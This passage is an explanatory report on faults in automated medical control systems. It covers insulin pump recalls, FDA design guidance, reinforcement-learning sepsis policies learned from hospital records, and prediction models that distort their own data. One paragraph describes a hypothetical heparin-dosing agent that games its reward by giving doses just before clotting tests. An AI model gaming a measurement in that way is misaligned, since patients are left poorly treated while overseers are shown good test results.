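In Insulet's Omnipod systems, a small pump called a pod sticks directly to the skin. Insulet announced in 2026 that some pods might have a small tear in the cannula, the thin tube that carries insulin into the body. The tear was just above the skin, so insulin could leak out before entering the body. The correction covered about 7 million pods, about 60% of which had already been used or had expired. Users might notice wetness or the smell of insulin, but Insulet acknowledged that a leak could go unnoticed.

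The glucose sensor was unaffected, but the pump's record of insulin on board would be too high because it would include insulin that had leaked onto the skin. Suppose glucose is 180 and the pump orders 1.4 units, half of which leaks. The 0.7 units that arrive lower glucose to 145 instead of 110. The algorithm counts the full 1.4 units as active and withholds further corrections until they should have worn off. It then orders 0.7 units, half of which also leaks, and glucose falls to 127.5.

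Feedback therefore makes up for a partial leak, but much more slowly than it should. A real leak would be worse than this example, because background insulin would also leak and glucose would drift upwards between corrections. If all the insulin leaks, the loop can't compensate.

A loop that partly compensates for a fault can also hide it. The FDA warns that a closed loop may keep a measurement stable while the patient deteriorates, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. If an insulin pump had a small leak, glucose might look nearly normal while the pump delivered more and more insulin. Illness can produce the same pattern, as can meals the user forgot to enter. If the algorithm had raised its estimate of the user's daily insulin needs during the leak, a replacement pod that didn't leak would at first deliver too much.

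### When a false fault report stops treatment

The Mobi pump alerts its user by sound and vibration. The software checks the electric current through the vibration motor, and some versions could wrongly detect a motor failure. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), the pump then stopped delivering insulin and cut its connections to the glucose sensor and the phone app. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that the recall affected more than 17,700 pumps. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November 2025.

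The Mobi's vibration motor does not deliver insulin, but the pump is designed to stop treatment if the motor fails, because a pump that can't alert its user could run for hours with a blockage nobody knew about. But the Mobi could still make a sound, so it could have kept delivering insulin, sounded an alarm and told the user to arrange a replacement. Instead, a doubtful reading about one of its two alert systems ended the treatment and shut off the glucose display, which the user needed to manage without the pump.

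Tandem's larger pump, the t:slim X2, had a similar weakness. Faulty speaker wiring could trigger a malfunction that stopped insulin, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. The malfunction also prevented audible alerts, according to Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which lists Tandem's other recalls too. The pump could therefore stop insulin without an audible warning to the user. HCAM's *FDA Alert* lists 59 reported injuries and no deaths.

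The false blockage alarms announced in November 2026 led to far more reports. Some Mobi pumps detected a blockage, or *occlusion*, when insulin was flowing normally, and suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed it. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice. Tandem recommended removing certain pumps and sent new instructions to users of all the others.

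False alarms of this kind are hard to avoid because a pump checks so often. Suppose it checks for a blockage every five minutes and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. Over 100 days it makes 28,800 checks and raises about three false alarms. If the user has one real blockage in that time, three of the four alarms are false. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real blockage.

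Stopping the pump during a real blockage does little harm, because insulin isn't getting through anyway, and it keeps pressure from building up and releasing a burst of insulin later. Stopping it for a false alarm, however, removes a treatment that was working. Tandem could reduce the harm from false alarms without changing the detector if the pump could safely test the flow again before suspending delivery for good.

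A faulty phone app can stop an insulin pump. In February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect app, which could crash and restart repeatedly on iPhones. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic that drained the pump's battery, and the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app*, 2024). By 15 April, 224 injuries had been reported (Cardiovascular Business, *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*, 2024). Tandem released a corrected version on 18 March, but in August it warned that some users still had the problem after updating. In October it was telling users to delete the app and install a newer version.

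### What the injury reports can show

These counts don't prove that the faults caused the injuries. A person whose glucose rose after a false blockage alarm may also have been ill, eaten more than usual or had a badly placed infusion set. Some injuries go unreported, while publicity about a recall can bring in reports that nobody would otherwise have made. We would also need the number of alarms of each kind to tell whether the motor fault, with four reported injuries, was more or less dangerous per alarm than the blockage alarms, with 1,248. Still, 1,248 serious reports with an obvious mechanism are more than enough reason to act.

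Most of the faults were outside the dosing rule, in a cannula, a speaker, a phone app, a blockage detector and a check on a vibration motor. A manual pump has many of the same parts. Insulet's correction covered pods for the automated Omnipod 5 and also for the Omnipod DASH and Eros, which do not adjust insulin by themselves. These faults are therefore weak evidence against automation when the alternative is another pump, but they matter a great deal when the alternative is injections.

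Of the faults described here, only the two Control-IQ+ defects, which produced wrong doses, clearly add to the risk of removing the approval step. If the pump had needed approval for each correction, a user might have refused a dose that made no sense, such as 3.3 units when glucose was already falling. Approving doses could not have prevented a leak or a false motor failure.

### What the FDA guidance and IEC 60601-1-10 ask for

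The FDA's guidance makes recommendations, so manufacturers can choose another approach that satisfies the law. It advises them to follow IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for developing controllers of physiological variables, or an equivalent method. The FDA refers to the standard for hazards, usability, alarms, data logging, fallback modes, disturbance analysis and measures of the controller's response, such as settling time and overshoot. The table applies the main recommendations to three of the faults.

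| Recommendation | Wrong trend after a sensor gap | Torn cannula | False motor failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the sensor | Only if the work covers missing readings | No, the sensor was right | No |
| Limit the dose | Reduces an overdose but does not reveal the fault | No | No |
| Monitor the pump and warn the user | No | Late, if glucose stays high | No, the monitoring was itself wrong |
| Plan the fallback mode | No, the software detected nothing | Only after someone finds the leak | Would reduce the harm |
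| Test on simulated patients | Yes, if the tests include gaps at high glucose | Shows the effect of a leak but can't find torn pods | Only with enough real pumps |
| Test with users | Unlikely | Could show whether users notice leaks | Could show whether users respond in time |

The FDA points out that a sensor accurate enough for a display may not be accurate enough for a controller. A person who sees a glucose reading of 80 mg/dL but feels thirsty may doubt the number, while a controller uses it anyway. Manufacturers should measure how the sensor's accuracy changes across its range, how long it takes to respond, and how it drifts over time. They should also decide what the controller does when the signal is poor or missing. This last point applies to the February 2025 defect, which a test with signal gaps above 255 mg/dL would probably have exposed.

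Validation before release would not catch a later manufacturing fault in a batch of sensors. For some devices, the FDA suggests monitoring the sensor during use and switching to a backup sensor or a fallback mode if it fails. A controller with two glucose sensors could detect that they disagreed, but it would need a third sensor or a blood test to determine which was wrong.

**Dose limits.** The FDA suggests limits on the amount delivered, on how fast delivery changes, and on the total over time, including any drug to which the body has not yet responded. In the misread-trend example, a cap of 2.5 units would have left the user at 90 mg/dL instead of 50. With a torn cannula, the same cap could block doses the user needed, because leaked insulin would count towards the limit.

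**Pump monitoring and alarms.** The FDA's list of hazards includes a difference between the amount the algorithm orders and the amount the patient gets. A pump can check that its motor has moved, but that check would not detect the tear in Insulet's pods, which was further along, outside the pump's casing. The guidance also recommends a warning when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. A large leak would eventually trigger this warning, but a small one might not, because delivery might never reach the maximum.

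According to the guidance, a fallback mode should not get in the way of a user who needs to take over, and its design should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. The Mobi's response to a false report of motor failure falls short of this, because users had to switch to injections just as the phone app stopped showing their current glucose readings. Following the recommendation would not have prevented the false report, but it could have made it much less harmful.

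Manufacturers can simulate the whole system, including the patient, sensor and pump, or connect a real device to a simulated patient. Full simulation can cover thousands of combinations of meals, sensor gaps and insulin sensitivities that would be impractical or unethical to try on people. The FDA generally expects the patient model used for testing to differ from the one used to design the controller. If both used the same model, the test would repeat any mistaken assumptions about the body. The FDA also recommends comparing the model's predictions with data not used to build it.

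Simulation is much less useful for finding rare hardware faults. Suppose one pump in 1,000 has a motor current that the software misreads. If a manufacturer connects 100 real pumps to simulated patients, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that none of them has the fault. The test would most likely miss the fault, which would affect about 18 of 17,700 pumps in use.

**Human factors.** When a device relies on its user to notice danger and intervene, the FDA asks for test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. It recognises that simulations may miss errors that appear only in real use. Volunteers in a laboratory are awake, know they are being tested and may be expecting a fault. If they respond to a blockage alarm in two minutes, the manufacturer has measured *R* for an alert adult in the daytime. It would need to test the alarm at night, and over several weeks of repeated false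 alarms, before claiming that *D* + *R* stays below *T* for a user asleep at home.

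## Learning which treatment works from patient records

The controllers described so far rely on well-established drug effects, such as insulin lowering glucose. For many other treatments, doctors do not know which dose suits which patient, so a developer can't write the policy down in advance. The developer can instead learn a policy from hospital records, which show what doctors gave to very large numbers of patients and what happened afterwards. If the developer misinterprets those records, the device could harm patients even when all its parts work correctly.

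### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

*Intelligible models for healthcare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It learned that patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than patients without it. This pattern was really in the records, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated these patients more intensively. The extra care brought their death rate below that of the other patients.

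The "low risk" prediction was correct under the usual care, but using it to send an asthmatic patient home could be fatal, because the patient would lose the care that had made the risk low. A predictive model estimates what will happen if care continues as before. Choosing a treatment requires comparing what would happen to the same patient under each option, and a record shows only what happened under the option the doctor chose. A more accurate model would not help, because it would learn the same asthma pattern more precisely.

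### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

A good drug can also look bad because sicker patients receive more treatment, so treatment is associated with bad outcomes. This bias is called *confounding by indication*.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have an infection, and half of them are severely ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

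| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

An algorithm trained only on the totals in the bottom row would learn to withhold the drug, although the drug helps in both groups. The totals are misleading because four in five treated patients were severely ill, but only one in five untreated patients were. If doctors treated everyone, 22.5% of patients would die, compared with 30% if they treated no one.

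Separating the patients by severity works here because the records give every patient's severity correctly. Suppose instead that the records put one patient in five in the wrong severity group. Among patients recorded as severe, 38% of the treated and 30% of the untreated die. Among those recorded as mild, 22.5% of the treated and 12% of the untreated die. The drug looks harmful in both groups, so an analyst who adjusted for recorded severity could still conclude that it harms patients when it actually helps them.

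### What the records must contain

Learning a policy from records depends on three conditions. The records must include every factor that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. Among similar patients, doctors must have sometimes taken each action being considered. States and outcomes must be defined so that patients in the same state are alike and a good score means the patient did well.

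No statistical test can confirm that the records include every reason for a doctor's treatment choices, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing. A doctor may give more of a drug because the patient's skin looks mottled or a relative says the patient is getting worse, and the records may not contain either fact in a form software can use.

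Gottesman and colleagues also show that an algorithm can misjudge an action doctors have never tried. They trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were no data on similar patients left untreated, so the algorithm rated an untried option above options with known bad results. A sudden change in practice leaves the same kind of gap. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) point out that if a drug is withdrawn for safety reasons, software trained on old records has no data about what to use instead.

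How researchers define a patient's state can change which treatment an algorithm recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups of similar measurements and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated the sorting on the same data from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Random choices among the 25 possible treatments would agree 4% of the time. The recommendations also depend on which actions the algorithm can choose from. When ventilation was the only available action, the algorithm recommended it noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to respond to a patient who needed more care. This excess disappeared when fluids and blood pressure drugs were added to the options.

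A badly chosen outcome can reward bad treatment. Challen and colleagues imagine software that doses heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and is rewarded based on periodic clotting tests. It might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, which would produce good test results but poor control of clotting between tests.

### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Developers want to know how a new policy would perform before they try it on patients. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating this from records of patients treated under a different policy. A common method, importance sampling, gives each old record a weight:

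*w* = ∏ₜ π₁(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π₀(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the patient's state at decision *t* and *a*ₜ is the treatment the patient received. π₁ is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment in that state, and π₀ is the probability that the doctors would. ∏ means the ratios for all the decisions are multiplied together. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of *w* × *R* over all patients, where *R* scores the outcome. A variant called weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights *w* instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

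The 1,000 patients with an infection show how this works for a single decision. If the new policy is never to give the drug, every treated patient gets a weight of 0. Severe cases had a 0.2 chance of going untreated, so each untreated one gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and stands in for five patients. Mild cases had a 0.8 chance, so each untreated one gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Among untreated patients, 50 severe cases and 40 mild cases died, so the weighted total is 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 deaths per 1,000 patients, the correct 30%.

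If the doctors had treated every severe case, only the untreated mild cases would count, and the weighted variant would put mortality under a policy of never treating anyone at 10%. That policy would look best because no severe case had gone untreated. The weights would add up to 500 instead of 1,000, which should alert the analyst, but dividing by their sum hides the shortfall. The method also needs a good estimate of π₀, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) stresses, and doctors don't record how likely they were to choose a different treatment.

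When there are many decisions per patient, most records go unused. A typical policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, so a record gets a weight of 0 if the doctor chose a different treatment even once. The table starts with 10,000 patients and assumes that the chance of the doctor agreeing with the policy is the same at every decision.

| Chance that the doctor's choice matches the policy | Records left after 1 decision | After 5 decisions | After 10 decisions |
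|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 3,487 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 3,277 | 1,074 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 10 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3 | Almost certainly none |

In the 50% row, the ten remaining patients represent all 10,000, so one more or one fewer death among them changes the estimated mortality by ten percentage points.

Real records also leave few patients for evaluating a learned policy. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients also had unusually short stays, at 3.7 four-hour steps compared with an average of 13. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

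### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy learned in this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors such as noradrenaline. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give, and the doses they give vary greatly.

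The developers took 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and split as much as 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm used 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results, to sort the patients at each step into 750 states. The policy could choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. For both treatments, one level was no dose, and the other four were quartiles of the doses doctors had given. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

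The developers used 80% of the Boston records to estimate how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. They did this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the model with the best lower confidence limit on the remaining Boston records. Finally, they tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, where they had to use survival to hospital discharge as the outcome.

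The estimated value, using weighted importance sampling, was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI's policy. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have given patients in the test data vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the 17% they received. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to be close to the recommended ones.

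The values are easier to judge as death rates. The reward comes at the end of the stay and is discounted by 1% per step, so for a stay of about 14 steps the value is roughly 0.99¹⁴ × (100 − 200 × mortality). By this conversion, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital, and the AI's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. If that were right, better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent about nine in ten deaths from sepsis, in a field where, according to the paper, new treatments had failed for more than a decade. A result that good is stronger evidence of a problem with the evaluation than of a good policy. Gottesman and colleagues made a similar conversion with one of their own estimates and found that it implied no deaths.

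### The dispute over the evidence

Gottesman and colleagues had set out most of the difficulties a few months before the AI Clinician appeared, using records from the same Boston database. Their co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's five developers, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

Their paper undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the policy. They plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and the recommended dose for three policies: one learned from the records, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three curves had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality near a gap of zero, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. If the recommended dose is always zero, the gap equals the dose, and sicker patients get larger doses, so mortality rises with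 the gap. The other two policies gave similar curves because most of their recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors used.

Formal off-policy evaluation was also inconclusive. One estimator ranked the learned policy above the doctors' decisions, while another ranked never treating anyone highest.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most runs, and argued that the same bias could be inflating the AI's score. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained their result, because a policy that benefited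 from untreated patients would have recommended no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

This answers the narrow criticism but not the broader one. The estimate still relies heavily on patients whose doctors mostly agreed with the policy, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways that the 750 states do not capture. The developers had softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every record's weight therefore stays above 0, but each disagreement between doctor and policy still multiplies the numerator of that weight by about 0.0004, so records with disagreements count for almost nothing.

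Two other points in the reply are weaker than they look. When the developers simulated patients treated under the doctors' policy, their model gave a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This shows that the model can reproduce past outcomes, but not whether it can predict the effect of treating patients differently. The developers also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

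The AI Clinician's developers had the better argument about which outcome to use. Jeter and colleagues favoured faster feedback, with drugs given in response to a fall in blood pressure. In their reply, the developers cited trials in which treatment improved a short-term measurement but survival got worse. A fast control loop, like the noradrenaline example at the beginning, can hold a pressure of 65 mmHg, but its readings cannot be used to tell whether 65 is the right target or whether fluid would have been better than noradrenaline. The AI Clinician was meant to answer those questions.

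The reply also rejected connecting the system to a pump. It described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use and needed prospective testing first. Some later work was less cautious. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, cited an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

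Simulated patients can show how large the error may be, because the researcher knows what would really have happened. In an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, described in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), off-policy evaluation rated a new sepsis policy well, but the policy did badly when they ran it in the simulator. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which developed another sepsis policy, left out statistical off-policy evaluation as too unreliable.

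Expert review is a useful check because it does not depend on the weights. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts scored the plans on a two-dimensional grid of treatments for each case, and the highest-scoring plan counted as optimal. Such scores would expose a policy that leaves the sickest patients untreated. They are less useful for finding out whether the experts are wrong, which is one of the main reasons to learn from outcomes.

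### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, usually receive noradrenaline first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but have little guidance on when. The policy only had to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival to discharge with changes in blood pressure, noradrenaline dose, organ failure and lactate, a blood marker of shock. The algorithm therefore received feedback every hour rather than only at the end, but the developers had to choose how much weight to give each component.

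The algorithm learned from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. In records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier in the illness, at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the algorithm's recommendations (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

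Kalimouttou and colleagues were much more open about confounding than most researchers. They reported an *E-value*, the strength of association an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. It was 1.46, so a factor associated with a 46% difference in each would be enough. By the same formula, about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. The model had no information on the source of the infection or how soon doctors treated it, for example by draining an abscess. A factor like that could plausibly reach 1.46.

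The result also depended on the settings, and was no longer statistically significant when the developers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. These changes alter the rule as well as the analysis, so a weaker result doesn't prove that the original was due to chance. A hospital would still have to choose one version to install, with little evidence to guide the choice.

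Opinions differed on what doctors should conclude from the study. *ICU Management & Practice* (2025) discussed it alongside another analysis of records, in which patients who got vasopressin within six hours had lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.69), and said that such consistent findings strengthened the case for starting early. But analyses of records can agree because they share a bias; for example, teams that start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely, a possibility that Kalimouttou and colleagues raise. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths, according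 to The Bottom Line's review *OVISS*.

The large VASSPR trial then tested whether starting vasopressin earlier helps. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* outlines its crossover design, which randomised hospitals rather than individual patients. One strategy recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other waited until 0.4. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that starting earlier did not reduce deaths among the 3,959 patients. Mortality after 28 days was 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one. Hospital stays were no shorter either, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia*.

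An odds ratio of 0.81 would have lowered a mortality of 33.0% to about 28.5%, a fall of 4.5 points instead of 1.2. The comparison is imperfect because VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, whereas the learned rule considers several measurements at once. The trial's two strategies also changed treatment for only some patients. Among those whose care was most likely to differ, 68% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43% under the higher one, a much smaller difference than between 87% and 31%. The learned rule could therefore still be better than usual care. But the simplest explanation for its apparent benefit, that earlier vasopressin saves lives, now has much less support.

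### Why records are still worth using

Gottesman and colleagues still think researchers should learn from patient records. They compare abandoning the records to telling a doctor to ignore colleagues and learn only from personal experience. In their view, the realistic goal is to find out which of the things doctors already do work best, and to suggest small changes worth testing.

An algorithm can search through far more treatment strategies than a trial can test. With 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps, there are about 10²⁵ treatment sequences, but a trial with four groups compares only four strategies. Patient records can help researchers choose which four to test. Even a biased analysis can be useful for this if it ranks promising candidates above poor ones more often than chance would, because the trial will reveal the mistakes.

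Some questions about treatment will never be answered by a trial. The condition may be too rare, the drug too old for any company to pay for a study, or the patients too ill with other diseases to qualify. Doctors still have to treat these people, and an estimate of a treatment's effect from carefully analysed records may be a better guide than habit.

This is a good reason to show the estimate to a doctor, but a poor reason to let software act on it. The doctor may know what the records are missing, such as that a surgeon is about to drain an abscess. With an advisory system, the doctor can use that knowledge to change the treatment. Without the approval step, the software would act without it in the cases where the policy is most likely to be wrong.

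### Evidence that would justify automatic action

A policy learned from patient records should pass several checks before developers test it in a trial. Its evaluation should include enough patients whose actual treatment matched the policy's recommendations, and developers should report how many there were. The recommendations should stay much the same when developers change the clustering, the length of the time steps or the weights in the reward. Specialists should also look for absurd recommendations, especially for the sickest patients.

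The software should then run on live data, with nobody acting on its output. This would reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, some laboratory results appeared in the AI Clinician's data at the time staff took the sample, before any doctor could have seen them. A live system would have to wait for the laboratory to report them.

After that, there is no good substitute for a randomised trial of the policy itself, which Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for before any use at the bedside. Such a trial would need about 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31%, or about 3,300 to detect a fall to 28.5%. Randomising whole hospitals rather than individual patients usually takes more. The trials of insulin pumps needed only a few hundred people because glucose responds within hours and a sensor measures it all day.

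Software can make such trials easier to run. MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a pilot study that uses decision support within the electronic health record to randomise patients to early or usual vasopressin. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team behind the learned vasopressin rule plans to introduce it in clinical settings before expanding nationally. If the team chose at random which hospitals received the rule first, the introduction would also serve as a trial.

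A successful trial of the advisory version would not justify letting the software act on its own, because doctors in the trial would have refused some of its advice. If they rejected one recommendation in ten and most of those were dangerous, the trial would show a benefit that the software could not deliver alone. Researchers would still have to compare the automatic version with the advisory one, at first within narrow safety limits.

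## How the loop's own interventions distort its data

Once a policy is in use, it changes the records that engineers later use to check and retrain it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the record shows a high-risk prediction for a patient who stayed well. This is an *intervention-altered outcome*, one that differs from what would have happened without the action the algorithm prompted. Engineers who retrain on such outcomes can mistake the effect of the treatment for a characteristic of the patients.

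### When success looks like error

Suppose software flags hospital patients whose risk of septic shock is above 30%. It flags 1,000 patients who each have a 40% risk if nobody treats them early. The alert prompts early treatment, which halves the risk. When engineers compare predictions with outcomes, they find 200 cases of shock where the software predicted 400. The predictions were right about what would have happened without the alert, but the software appears to have predicted twice the true risk.

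If the engineers retrain the model on the recent records, it estimates a 20% risk for patients like these. That is below the 30% threshold, so the model does not flag them, the early treatment stops, and the risk returns to 40%. In the next period, 400 patients develop shock instead of 200. If the engineers retrain again, the alerts come back. Each model is accurate for the period that supplied its data, but the hospital uses it in the next period, when treatment has changed and its estimates are wrong.

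Researchers call a model a victim of its own success when the successful interventions it prompts make it appear less accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models with the most successful interventions may appear the least accurate, and that clinicians may then stop trusting them.

The distortion can be very large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) tested a published model that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. To simulate successful alerts, the study altered the model's data so that some untreated patients whom the model had flagged counted as treated, and some of their bad outcomes as prevented. It measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score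 than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model did not change. It fell below 0.5 because the simulated alerts had prevented most of the events among high-scoring patients, so the remaining events were mainly among low-scoring ones.

### When harm looks like accuracy

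The opposite happens when a model predicts a poor outcome and doctors therefore withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies, as predicted. After several years, engineers retrain the model, and the predicted survival for such patients drops to 0%. If ECMO had meanwhile improved enough to save some of them, the records could not show it, because none of them received it.

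This is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) cites the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The doctors may well be right that the treatment is futile, but the score's accuracy can't confirm it.

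Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the danger with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has treated 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always given everyone radiotherapy. After six months, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive, so a model trained on these records predicts 60% and 40% survival. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital then reserves radiotherapy for the slow-growing group, which has the better predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Without it, only 20 patients in that group survive, while the slow-growing group, which gained nothing from the treatment, still has 60 survivors. Twenty more people die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

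### What accuracy can and cannot reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a "non-trivial subset" of prediction models can harm patients while their *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients by risk, stays the same or improves. Their proof covers a deliberately simple case with one yes-or-no patient feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The policy treats patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, whether the outcome is good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack.

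The result does not depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so even an excellent validation study offers no protection. In a numerical experiment, harm occurred even without extreme treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 as patients did worse.

Within these assumptions, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Patients treated under the new policy | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
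|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The sepsis alert fits the first row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign, and the radiotherapy policy fits the last, where a rise is a bad sign. Few real hospitals fit any row exactly, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the software arrived. The table is more useful as a warning against automatically withdrawing a model when its AUC falls.

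The second theorem concerns *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a calibrated model predicts a 40% risk for a group, about 40% of the group will have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients, either deployment does not change the treatment or the treatment has no effect. In the sepsis example, if the model predicted 400 cases and 400 occurred, the alerts would have prevented no cases.

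A useful alert should therefore make the model less well calibrated, and the direction of the error is informative. The radiotherapy model would have predicted 40 survivors in the fast-growing group, so a hospital that found 20 would have a reason to investigate. But a sicker group of patients could cause the same shortfall. Retraining would also remove the discrepancy, because the new model would correctly predict 20% survival.

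### Retraining on a model's own effects

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such problems under the name *performative prediction*. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the distribution of patient records that results from using it. The model's expected error in use is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ),

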